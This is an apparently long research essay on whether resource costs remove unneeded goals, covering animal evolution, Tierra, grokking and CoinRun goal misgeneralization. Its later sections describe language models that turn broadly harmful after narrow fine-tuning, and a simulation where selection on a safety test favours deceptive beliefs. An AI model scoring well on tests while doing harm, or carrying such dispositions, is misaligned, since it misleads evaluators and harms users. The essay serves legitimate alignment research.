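Learning isn't a goal, but it depends on nerve cells, as motives do, so studies of learning can show whether maintaining extra circuitry puts an animal at a measurable disadvantage. Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning and reported in 2003 that the flies' larvae competed less well than other larvae. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, lists several similar results: flies bred for learning had shorter lives, flies bred for long-term memory coped less well with drying out, and guppies bred for large brains tended to have fewer young.

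But the list also includes benefits. The large-brained guppies survived better among predators. Male worms bred to learn about smells died sooner but sired more offspring. The pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild, though this was a correlation and the researchers did not measure how much energy fast and slow learners used.

In another breeding experiment, *What are the costs of learning?* found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs between parasitic wasps bred for fast learning and ordinary wasps. But when the researchers stopped selecting for fast learning, learning speed gradually fell back to the ordinary level, and it fell faster than in lines where they had only weakened the selection. They took this as a sign of a small holding cost that their other measurements had missed. Tracking a trait over generations can reveal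 a smaller disadvantage than measuring individual animals can.

Whether an experiment detects a trait's disadvantage can also depend on how much food the animals get. *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity* describes three species of fruit fly that researchers bred to resist parasitic wasps. With plenty of food, resistant larvae survived competition as well as ordinary ones. With a tenth as much food, they survived less than half as well in two of the species and about a third as well in the other. Resistance is an immune defence, not a motive, but the same could easily be true of nerve cells. If a shortage that halved survival came once in a hundred generations, the average disadvantage would be about 0.7 percent per generation. That is enough to reduce a trait from half the population to 1 percent in about 660 generations, even though an experimenter would find no disadvantage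 in 99 generations out of 100.

These experiments push a trait beyond its natural level, often by favouring genes that also have other effects. Those effects, rather than the energy that learning uses, may be why fewer of the flies' larvae survive. We also can't confidently use the disadvantage of a fly that learns much better to estimate that of a fly with one extra minor preference, which may be too small for any laboratory to detect.

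### Eyes in the dark

The Mexican tetra is a small fish that lives in rivers and caves, and the cave populations have lost their eyes. *Expression of extraocular opsin genes and light-dependent basal activity of blind cavefish* reports that they have lived in the dark for 20,000 years or more and that their genes for vision are now much less active. Some genes for light-sensitive proteins outside the visual system still work. Since eyes use a lot of energy, the cave fish look like a natural example of a resource cost removing a trait.

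Cave fish probably had enough time to lose their sight through selection. If a generation takes two years, 20,000 years is 10,000 generations, and selection could have reduced the sighted share of the population from half to 1 percent if sight lowered reproduction by only five parts in 10,000. The measured energy savings in cave fish are far larger than that. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, made river fish and cave fish swim at a fixed speed and measured how much oxygen they used. River fish used more during the day, even in constant darkness. Fish from one cave had no such rhythm, and in their natural conditions they used 27 percent less energy than river fish. If even a hundredth of this saving translated into additional offspring, the advantage would be about five times what selection needed.

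This measurement is of a daily rhythm, not eyes, and it doesn't prove that saving energy caused the loss of either. Saving energy increases reproduction only if food limits reproduction. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* points out that few researchers have checked whether food is scarce in these caves. Charles Breder, who was perhaps more experienced than anyone at watching the fish there, doubted that it was. But conditions may have been different when the first fish arrived.

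A blind electric fish from another cave also gives reason for doubt. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that cave-dwelling *Eigenmannia* have lost their eyes but still produce strong electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. The researchers infer that food is plentiful and that the eyes were lost through random mutation, with little pressure to save energy. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because the fish navigate by their electric fields and may have to produce them however scarce food is. A hungry fish would then benefit even more from saving energy elsewhere, including on eyes.

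Losing their eyes might also have helped cave fish by freeing the developing head for something more useful. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, tested whether eye loss improved prey capture. Very young cave fish catch prey in the dark better than young river fish do, so the researchers crossed the two forms and studied the grandchildren, which had a mixture of their traits. Those with smaller eyes caught no more prey than those with larger eyes. This counts against one possible benefit of losing eyes, but the fish could still have gained in other ways.

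The loss of an organ that uses a lot of energy does not by itself show that its energy use caused the loss. Eyes also aren't goals, so a fish without them could want food, safety and mates just as much as its ancestors did, and could use the energy it saved to pursue them.

### Fear without snakes

The psychologist Richard Coss found that ground squirrels whose ancestors had long lived without snakes still feared them. Biologists use the term *relaxed selection* when a pressure that once maintained a trait weakens or disappears, as the threat of snakes did for these squirrels. David Lahti and colleagues reviewed many traits under relaxed selection in 2009.

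The fear may last because it uses so few resources. A squirrel that never meets a snake never runs from one, so the fear has no acting cost apart from false alarms at sticks and roots. The river fish's daily rhythm, by contrast, kept using energy even in constant darkness. If nothing sets off the fear, selection can act only on its holding cost, which could easily be too small to matter in a population of squirrels.

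The circuits that make a squirrel wary of snakes may also help it avoid other predators, or they may belong to a more general system for noticing danger. In that case, the genes behind the fear of snakes are still useful even though the fear has lost its original use.

The squirrels may also just need more time to lose the fear. As an invented example, suppose the fear depends on ten genes with no other use, and each copy of each gene has a one in a million chance per generation of a mutation that disables it. If these mutations don't affect reproduction, the species will lose one of the genes about every 100,000 generations. An organ that depended on 200 such genes would lose one about every 5,000 generations. A complicated organ could therefore decay long before a simple fear, even if neither used any resources.

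Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing populations that have lived without snakes for different lengths of time, counting false alarms, and testing whether squirrels with a weaker fear of snakes are worse at avoiding other dangers. Without such evidence, the fear's persistence is a counterexample to the claim that useless motives disappear quickly, but we can infer little from it about what would happen after millions of generations.

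### Human families

Humans are the best-known example of agents whose extra goals reduce reproduction. Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, and *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that nobody has an instinctive revulsion at condoms. The reduction can be very large by the standards of population genetics. If a heritable taste for other pursuits halved the number of children a person had and passed intact from parent to child, the share of people with that taste would fall from half to 1 percent in about seven generations. Such tastes survive because they don't pass intact from parent to child and because modern contraception is so recent.

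The population geneticist Ronald Fisher studied about 2,000 British aristocrats and found a correlation of 0.20 between the number of children people had and the number their parents had. Because parents and children share about half their genes, he doubled the correlation and attributed 40 percent of the variation in family size to genetic differences. *The Biodemography of Fertility* explains that this is probably too high because families also share money, religion and ideas about how many children are normal. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* reports that a study of the gaps between births, which controlled for many outside influences, put the genetic share at only about 15 percent.

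Even a heritability of 15 percent could have large effects on fertility if conditions stayed the same. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Large families contribute more people to the next generation, so the average mother of a child born today has 2.5 children, one more than the average woman. If fathers differ in the same way and 15 percent of the difference passes on through genes, the next generation will have 1.65 children on average. Fertility would rise from 1.5 to the replacement level of 2.1 in about four generations, or roughly a century.

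But conditions change. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that the spread of birth control reduced the differences in family size on which selection acts. If the variance in the example were half as large, the rise would take twice as long. A new social environment can also change which genes lead to larger families, and selection then starts again with different genes.

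Studies of families are consistent with a weak and changeable influence. In developed countries, people have about 4 percent more children for each additional sibling, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, or about 3 percent more after adjusting for education and similar differences. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link has weakened in France. After adjusting for social and economic differences, it was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Genes can't have changed much in forty years, so the weakening must come mostly from changes in how people live.

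These studies also don't measure a wish for children. People might inherit a tendency to marry young, to be careless with contraception or to enjoy the company of babies, and selection would favour any of these if it led to more children. Selection may plausibly be strengthening a direct wish for children in some populations, but evidence that people from large families tend to have large families themselves doesn't establish this.

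Even if selection strengthened the wish for children, it would not make people care only about spreading their genes. The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children's minds moved into computers and the children no longer had genes. Surely most wouldn't. Wanting children is a proxy for reproductive success, though a closer one than wanting sex, and selection could make it very strong while people still enjoyed music. The essay also imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical calculation that finds equally safe and fertile places. Few people would accept, though someone who cared only about spreading their genes would if the calculation worked better.

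*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that none of this has harmed humanity in evolutionary terms. There are over 10,000 times as many humans as expected for a typical great ape species. The essay also argues that if intelligence and its extra goals usually undermined reproduction, we might find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that stopped having children. We don't, although the essay concedes that we could only be here to notice if our own ancestors had kept reproducing.

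Critics reply that the size of a species is the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than their neighbours will spread through the whole species, even if it makes every member slightly less fertile and the species then dies out. Humanity's success therefore shows that a species can flourish while its members have many extra goals, but it does not show whether people with fewer of these goals would have more descendants than the rest.

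### Whether fitness was ever a target

The writer Kaj Sotala objects to the idea that evolution optimised people for fitness and that they then turned to other things. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never the target of selection. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Out of 100 moths, the breeder lets all 36 of the palest reproduce, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. The frequency of the gene variant for pale wings rises from 60 to 67.5 percent. A biologist could calculate that this variant had higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Any trait a breeder selected for would have higher fitness by definition.

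In nature, what selection favours also keeps changing. Sotala describes bacteria that make a poison and its antidote. While they are rare, the poison kills their competitors and they spread. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too. This leaves the bacteria unprotected, so one that makes both has an advantage again. Resource costs do remove traits in this example, but the cycle repeats and never settles on a bacterium with no traits left to remove.

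Sotala adds that people still pursue most of the goals selection gave them. Long before modern contraception, they wanted children and many other things, and how they weighed these depended on their circumstances. Foragers who have to carry their infants want fewer children than farmers who can put their children to work. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On this view, a couple who choose a career over a third child are making an old kind of trade-off. One critic answers that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, and that this is why contraception has had such large effects wherever it arrived.

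Another reply is that the breeder chooses a colour and fitness follows from that choice, whereas for moths in a sooty city, survival determines which colour spreads. Birds see pale moths more easily there and eat them. If dark moths survive better when the trees are black and pale ones when the trees are clean, it seems natural to say that selection has favoured survival and reproduction throughout. But one could equally say that it has always favoured a single conditional trait, a colour that matches the trees.

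The critics' favourite example is the sperm bank. A few donors have hundreds of children, and many other men know they could do the same with less effort than they put into video games, but they don't. Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so selection never favoured an urge to visit one. Both sides agree about what happened, and the critics think his explanation describes how agents come to have goals that differ from what selection rewards.

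Sotala's literal reading also applies to training, but he expects it to matter less there because designers can keep the target fixed. A critic points out that gradient descent isn't directed at low loss in general either, since each step depends only on the current examples. If shifting pressures mean that evolution has no objective, training doesn't seem to have one either.

The objection matters most for claims about where drift toward pure optimisation ends. If selection favours a changing collection of traits, it may not leave behind a stable single goal. The objection matters much less for whether a particular drive will survive, because a drive tends to become rarer in conditions where it leads to fewer offspring, whether or not anyone calls fitness the target.

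## Experiments with digital organisms and small neural networks

In computer experiments, researchers can set the resource cost of a trait instead of estimating it, and they can rerun the same experiment at a different cost. However, most of these experiments track pieces of code or groups of connections rather than goals.

### Programs that copy themselves

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. Once the 60,000-instruction memory was about 80 percent full, the system deleted programs to make room, mostly old ones and ones that had made many errors. Random copying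 errors produced new variants.

The programs took turns on the processor. A program with L instructions got a turn whose length was proportional to L^p, where Ray chose p. Copying took about ten steps per instruction, so the number of turns a program needed to copy itself was roughly proportional to L^(1 − p). With p = 0, a program half as long as another needed half as many turns. With p = 1, length made no difference, and with p above 1, longer programs copied themselves faster.

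Ray's choice of p determined whether extra code was a burden. When short programs had the advantage, small ones multiplied. The smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as Ray's original, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine. Its shorter length explains only a 3.6-fold speedup, so it must also have used fewer steps per instruction. When long programs had the advantage, length usually rose into the upper hundreds, and in one run it passed 23,000. With p = 1, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million steps.

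Ray also ran contests between programs of different lengths, with mutation switched off and short programs at an advantage. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle. A 93-instruction program competing with the 79-instruction one died out after about 6 million steps. An 89-instruction program that needed about 40 percent more steps than normal to copy itself lasted less than 1 million steps. With about 375 programs in memory, each taking some 800 steps to copy itself, a generation lasts roughly 300,000 steps. By the earlier formula, a 1 percent disadvantage would take about 140 million steps to reduce a program from half the population to 1 percent. The 79- and 80-instruction programs may therefore have coexisted only because the contest was too short.

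Parasites appeared within the first few million steps of a typical run. In one case, a change to a single bit turned the label at the start of the copying routine into the label that marked the program's end. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only that part, without the routine. The new program couldn't copy itself alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so it used a neighbour's copying routine. Similarly, cuckoos that lay their eggs in other birds' nests don't build nests or feed their young. An agent could lose a motive in this way, even if the motive's function was still essential, because other agents kept performing it.

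The parasites never took over. When hosts became rare, parasites could no longer find a copying routine nearby, so they died out and the hosts recovered. Extra code survived in part of the population because the shorter parasites depended on it. Parasites also helped other long programs survive. Ray put together 20 types of self-copying program of different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he added the parasite and ran a similar contest, 16 types survived, including the parasite.

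Some programs later evolved resistance to parasites, and others took a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Selection produced new functions even where processor time was scarce, because a function could bring in more time than it used. The same would apply to an extra goal that led an agent to take resources from its rivals.

### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks with and without a penalty for connections. Each network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to determine whether both sides showed a pattern that counted as an object. In 50 runs, networks reproduced according to their accuracy alone. In another 50, the number and length of their connections also counted against them a quarter of the time. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted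 25,000 generations.

The charge made the networks modular, meaning they divided into clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. The median score on a standard measure of modularity was 0.42 with the charge and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into separate clusters in 56 percent of the runs with the charge and in none of the runs without it. The median network was also more accurate with the charge (100 percent) than without it (98 percent), perhaps because a network with fewer connections has fewer settings to get right.

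Clune and colleagues also tested whether random loss of connections would have the same effect. They made mutations that delete connections ten times more common than those that add them, but the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Selection against a resource cost therefore had an effect here that random damage did not. The bacteria that lost the ability to use some foods, by contrast, seem to have lost it through random damage rather than selection against a cost.

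Modularity makes it easier for evolution to produce a variant that lacks a particular goal, because a mutation that disables one module is less likely to damage the others. Clune and colleagues took networks that had mastered one task and gave them a new one, reporting whether an object appeared on either side. The new task needed the same two detectors but combined their results differently, much as an agent might keep its perceptions and change how it acts on them. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the medians were 12 and about 220.

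A small holding cost could therefore help remove a goal indirectly, by first separating it from the rest of the network. But this separation would also protect the goal from mutations elsewhere in the network that might otherwise have destroyed it. Both detectors in the experiment survived because they were useful, so it is unclear how long a useless third one would have lasted.

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalizing connections also produces networks whose modules form a hierarchy. Hierarchy made networks adapt faster, even after the researchers controlled for modularity. But it might make some goals harder to remove if several higher-level functions relied on the same lower-level part.

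### When a network discards what it memorised

Ordinary training doesn't penalise the number or length of connections, but weight decay penalises large weights. The effect of this penalty is easiest to see in grokking, the delayed improvement on new examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. The main network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

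During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers to the training pairs but did badly on the other pairs.

**A general method then formed.** This took until about pass 9,400, and accuracy on new pairs hardly changed in the meantime. The network came to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by adding their angles. For every possible answer c to a + b, it computed

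cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which has its largest value, 1, when c is correct. A wrong answer can come close to 1 for one value of k, but the network used five values and added the results, so the correct answer stood out.

**Finally, weight decay removed the memorised answers.** Accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent by around pass 14,000. The network had learned the general method some time earlier, but the memorised solution had been interfering with it on new pairs.

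Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by removing the general method's contribution to the network's output. Early in training, this barely affected performance on the training pairs. During the middle period it hurt performance more and more, so the network must have been relying less on memory. The sum of the squared weights fell as the general method formed and fell faster during the cleanup. Weaker decay delayed grokking, and networks without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalised in these experiments.

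The memorised answers were correct on the training pairs and added no computing time, so their only disadvantage was a holding cost. The penalty was also unusually strong. Each step removed 0.1 percent of every weight, 100 times as much as in the earlier language-model example. Over the 4,600 steps of the cleanup, a weight that nothing sustained would shrink by 99 percent, compared with less than 5 percent at the language-model setting.

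### Why less data reverses the result

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) try to explain why the general method replaces memorising. A network gives each possible answer a score, and the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others. Gradient descent can widen this gap by enlarging the weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some computation) *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. When two circuits give the same answers, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other. On their account, the general circuit is more efficient, but memorising comes first because it is quicker to learn.

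The less efficient circuit may only shrink, however. Varma and colleagues show in a simplified model that it can either vanish or survive at reduced strength, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. For a rough version of the calculation, suppose that doubling every weight in a circuit multiplies its output by 2^κ, where κ is the number of layers. Suppose also that the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large for the same output, which makes its squared penalty four times as large. If it supplies a share f of the total output, the combined penalty is proportional to

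(1 − f)^(2/κ) + 4·f^(2/κ)

With one layer, this is lowest at f = 0.2, so the memorising circuit still produces a fifth of the output. With three layers, it is lowest at f = 0, so the circuit disappears. The same holding cost can therefore weaken a redundant mechanism in one network and eliminate it in another.

The explanation also predicts that the result depends on the amount of data. The general method works for any number of pairs with the same weights, but a memorising circuit needs larger weights for each added pair. Varma and colleagues confirmed both points by measuring networks that used only one of the two methods. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of pairs.

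To test this, they trained networks on every pair until the networks learned the general method, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a threshold size, the networks went back to memorising, even though the general method already gave the right answer to everything in the subset, and accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. As the researchers had predicted, changing the strength of weight decay did not move the threshold, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more without changing which is more efficient. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on amounts of data near the threshold, and at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, as expected if the two circuits were about equally strong.

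Resource costs can thus remove the better solution. By analogy, an agent that had learned the core objective in varied surroundings might lose it during later training on a narrow range of cases, but only if a proxy goal earned as much reward there with smaller weights. The analogy is loose because these networks only add numbers and have nothing we would ordinarily call a goal.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may also tend to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They also assume two kinds of solution with nothing in between, whereas a language model combines many circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic.

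Researchers have since found grokking in other kinds of network, although some had suspected that it was peculiar to transformers, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025). A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still explains grokking by the gradual growth of a general circuit and its greater efficiency under weight decay. It adds that researchers can induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. What a network discards may therefore depend on how engineers set it up, as well as on which solution is more efficient.

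### Two goals with the same cost

The two ways of adding used weights of different sizes, so weight decay could favour one of them. Langosco and colleagues, who also built the keys and chests task, studied two goals that training was much less likely to distinguish. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

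In the training levels, an agent whose goal was to get the coin could make exactly the same moves as one whose goal was to reach the end. Both would take the same time, run the same risks and get the same reward, so acting costs couldn't favour either goal. If holding costs differed, they probably favoured running right, since an agent can do that without recognising coins. Langosco and colleagues say that running right seems to have been easier to learn.

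In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the way the network learns.

The CoinRun agent also shows how hard it can be to say which goal a system has. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor seemed to be pursuing a direction, even though the critic's estimates favored a location, and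 neither responded to the coin as the designers intended. Anyone measuring the resources this agent's goal uses would have to decide which part to measure.

The agent improved when the two goals led to different behaviour in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, and the agent became much more likely to go for it in new levels. Ignoring the coin in those training levels would have reduced the average reward by at most 2 percent, so a small loss was enough to change the agent's behaviour once it occurred in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were.

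Researchers have since looked for ways to teach the intended goal with less of this evidence, including the training methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. *CoinRun* (2023) claims success with an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved but received no information about reward there. If the claim is correct, the agent's learning algorithm separated the goals without any loss of reward to guide it.

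### A simulated population of AI models

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates a population of AI models that reproduce according to their scores on a safety test. The simulation represents developers building new models from those that tested well. Each model holds a fixed number of *beliefs*, and each belief has an alignment signal (its effect on the test score) and a true value (the good or harm it does in the world). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. True value has no direct effect on reproduction.

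In the simplest version, both numbers vary around zero with a correlation ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This share is 25 percent when ρ = 0, about 10 percent when ρ = 0.8, and zero when ρ = 1. With ρ = 0, the share rose to an average of 35 percent over 50 runs, because selection favoured beliefs that raised the score whether or not they did harm.

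Later versions added mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs with others. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly negative. Eicher then tried several remedies. Evaluators who became better at detecting true value reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised true value, with almost no change in test scores.

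The simulation can't show whether resource costs remove goals, because holding a belief uses no resources. Mutation always replaces one belief with another, so no model can become simpler. Eicher lists the fixed number of beliefs as a limitation. It matters because a model's score on a question is a weighted average of the signals of the beliefs that the question activates. A model with two equally active beliefs, with signals of 2 and 1, scores 1.5, but it would score 2 if it could drop the weaker belief. Selection would then favour models with a single belief, even though holding more would use no resources.

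If the score were a sum, the model would score 3 and selection would favour keeping both beliefs. Selection would still favour keeping both with a resource penalty of 0.5 per belief, but a penalty of 1.5 would remove the weaker one. A simulation could therefore appear to show drift toward pure optimisation just because its designer used an average instead of a sum. Anyone who adds resource penalties to such a model would also need to run it without them.

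### An experiment that would measure a goal

These studies show selection removing redundant code and circuits, or favouring goals and beliefs that do well on a chosen measure. None gives an agent a known extra goal, varies how many resources that goal uses, and measures whether the goal persists. An experiment using a modified version of CoinRun could do this.

Researchers would first reward an agent for collecting both gems and coins, then stop rewarding the gems. They would measure how strongly the agent still pursued gems using separate test levels in which a gem lay some distance off the route to the coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that takes eight extra steps to reach a gem gives up about 7.7 percent of the coin's value. The test levels should have new layouts and blocked paths, because an agent that finds an unfamiliar route to a gem is probably pursuing it, while one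 that only repeats old movements may be acting from habit.

After the gem rewards stopped, copies of the agent would continue training under different conditions.

| Gems in the training levels | Weight decay | What the condition would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Forgetting without either cost |
| None | On | The holding cost |
| Directly on the route to the coin | Off | Learning that gems no longer earn reward |
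| Off the route | Off | The acting cost |
| Off the route | On | Both costs together |

Each condition would need many agents, since Varma and colleagues found large differences between networks that started from different random weights. The researchers would also need networks of several sizes, because a goal that uses spare capacity in a large network might be replaced by something useful in a small one.

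Weight decay could also weaken the agent's interest in gems simply because it weakens everything the agent no longer uses. To test this, the researchers could teach the agent to recognise another symbol that had never affected its movements, then compare how quickly the goal and this unused skill faded. If both faded at the same rate, the holding cost would be real, but no higher for goals than for other things the agent doesn't use.

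Researchers would need to vary the acting cost over a wide range, which they could do by changing both the length of the detour and the share of levels that contain gems. A five-step detour in 1 percent of levels, for example, gives an average loss of only about 0.05 percent. If the acting cost removes the goal, the goal should fade sooner when the average loss is larger. If it fades equally fast at every cost, something other than the acting cost is responsible.

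An agent might stop collecting gems but keep most of the mechanisms that made it seek them. The researchers could test this by rewarding gems again and comparing how quickly the agent learns to collect them with how quickly an agent that had never learned to seek them does. Much faster learning by the first agent would suggest that training had suppressed the goal without removing it, although the agent might only have kept its ability to recognise gems. Teaching the second agent to recognise gems without seeking them before the comparison would help to separate these explanations.

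The same game could test the evolutionary half of the question. Agents would inherit their networks with random mutations, and the researchers would set how much collecting gems reduced how many offspring they had. By Kimura's reasoning, the outcome should depend on population size. If gem collecting reduced reproduction by 0.1%, that should barely affect how long it lasted in a population of 100 agents but make it disappear far sooner in a population of 100,000, provided that mutations could remove it without other damage.

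## What language models keep and lose in training

Language models are far larger than the networks in those experiments, and developers train them in stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and usually add reinforcement learning. A later stage may not reward everything the network learned earlier, so researchers can check whether it keeps what no longer helps. They mostly track abilities or patterns of answers, because a language model's goals are hard to identify.

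### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

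Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised dictators, although no training example asked about politics. They had therefore acquired a disposition that went well beyond what the training rewarded. Calling this disposition a goal may be too strong, because the evidence is mostly the models' answers to questions.

In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models don't learn only the narrow behaviour they are trained on. They trained models on bad medical advice instead of insecure code. After 6,000 examples, a model gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions, and about 40 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a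 sixth of the data, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well.

The researchers then penalised the model for departing from its original answers on subjects other than medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A network can therefore learn the narrow disposition without the broad one, and the researchers could compare the two.

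For both versions, the researchers left the original network unchanged and trained a small add-on, so the size of the add-on's weights indicates how large a change each disposition needs. They scaled the weights up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general version reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights, and its loss rose more slowly when they mixed random noise into the add-ons. When they removed the penalty from narrow versions and continued training, these became broadly misaligned.

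This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a difference in the resources a language model needs to maintain each of two dispositions, and the result favours the broader one. Weight decay should also favour the broader disposition, as it favours efficient circuits in small networks. But the experiment doesn't show that smaller weights caused the preference, because the lower loss alone could explain it.

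Surprisingly, a model that behaves badly everywhere fits bad medical advice better than one that specialises in it. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model must first distinguish medical questions from others, and that its rare mistakes greatly increase its loss. The loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives 0.55 when it recognises a medical question and 0.001 when it doesn't, and it misses 2 percent of them, its average loss is 0.72, even though it does better on the other 98 percent. It would have to miss fewer than about 1.5 percent to have a lower average loss than the general model.

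A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so a model could give bad advice on medical and borderline questions without also giving harmful answers to unrelated ones, such as offering to invite Hitler to dinner. Another pointed out that the researchers had generated the bad advice by briefly instructing a model to be subtly harmful. A personality change that takes two sentences to describe might be easier to learn than a rule about when to apply it.

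On either explanation, the network needs extra machinery to confine its harmful answers to medicine, but nothing extra to give them on other subjects. Pressure to use fewer resources then favours the behaviour that training never rewarded. This fits the view that training tends to find compact solutions, although the compact solution here differs from the behaviour shown in the training data.

Other ways of training have not easily produced the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. None of their schedules clearly reduced misalignment without raising the training loss.

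### When the network has room for the narrow lesson

Training doesn't always produce the broad solution. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources, restricts the change in each block of weights to a small number of directions, called the *rank*. Answers to general questions were misaligned 3.4 percent of the time after low-rank adaptation at rank 32, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. In a separate series of runs, broad misalignment fell as the rank rose.

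| Rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a tightly restricted update has too little capacity to build a mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens a misaligned disposition that the network already has and that happens to help. With more capacity, training can build the narrow mechanism. If this is right, a shortage of capacity strengthens a network's unwanted dispositions. However, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low rates of misalignment at every rank, so the pattern may not hold across models.

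They also penalised full fine-tuning for moving the weights away from their starting values. If penalising weight size were enough to favour broad dispositions, a stronger penalty should have produced more broad misalignment. The rate of broad misalignment stayed at about 1 percent or below, while the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9 percent to zero. Here the penalty removed the skill that training rewarded without producing a broad disposition in its place. This was a single series of runs, and it can't show whether such a penalty would preserve broad misalignment where it already exists.

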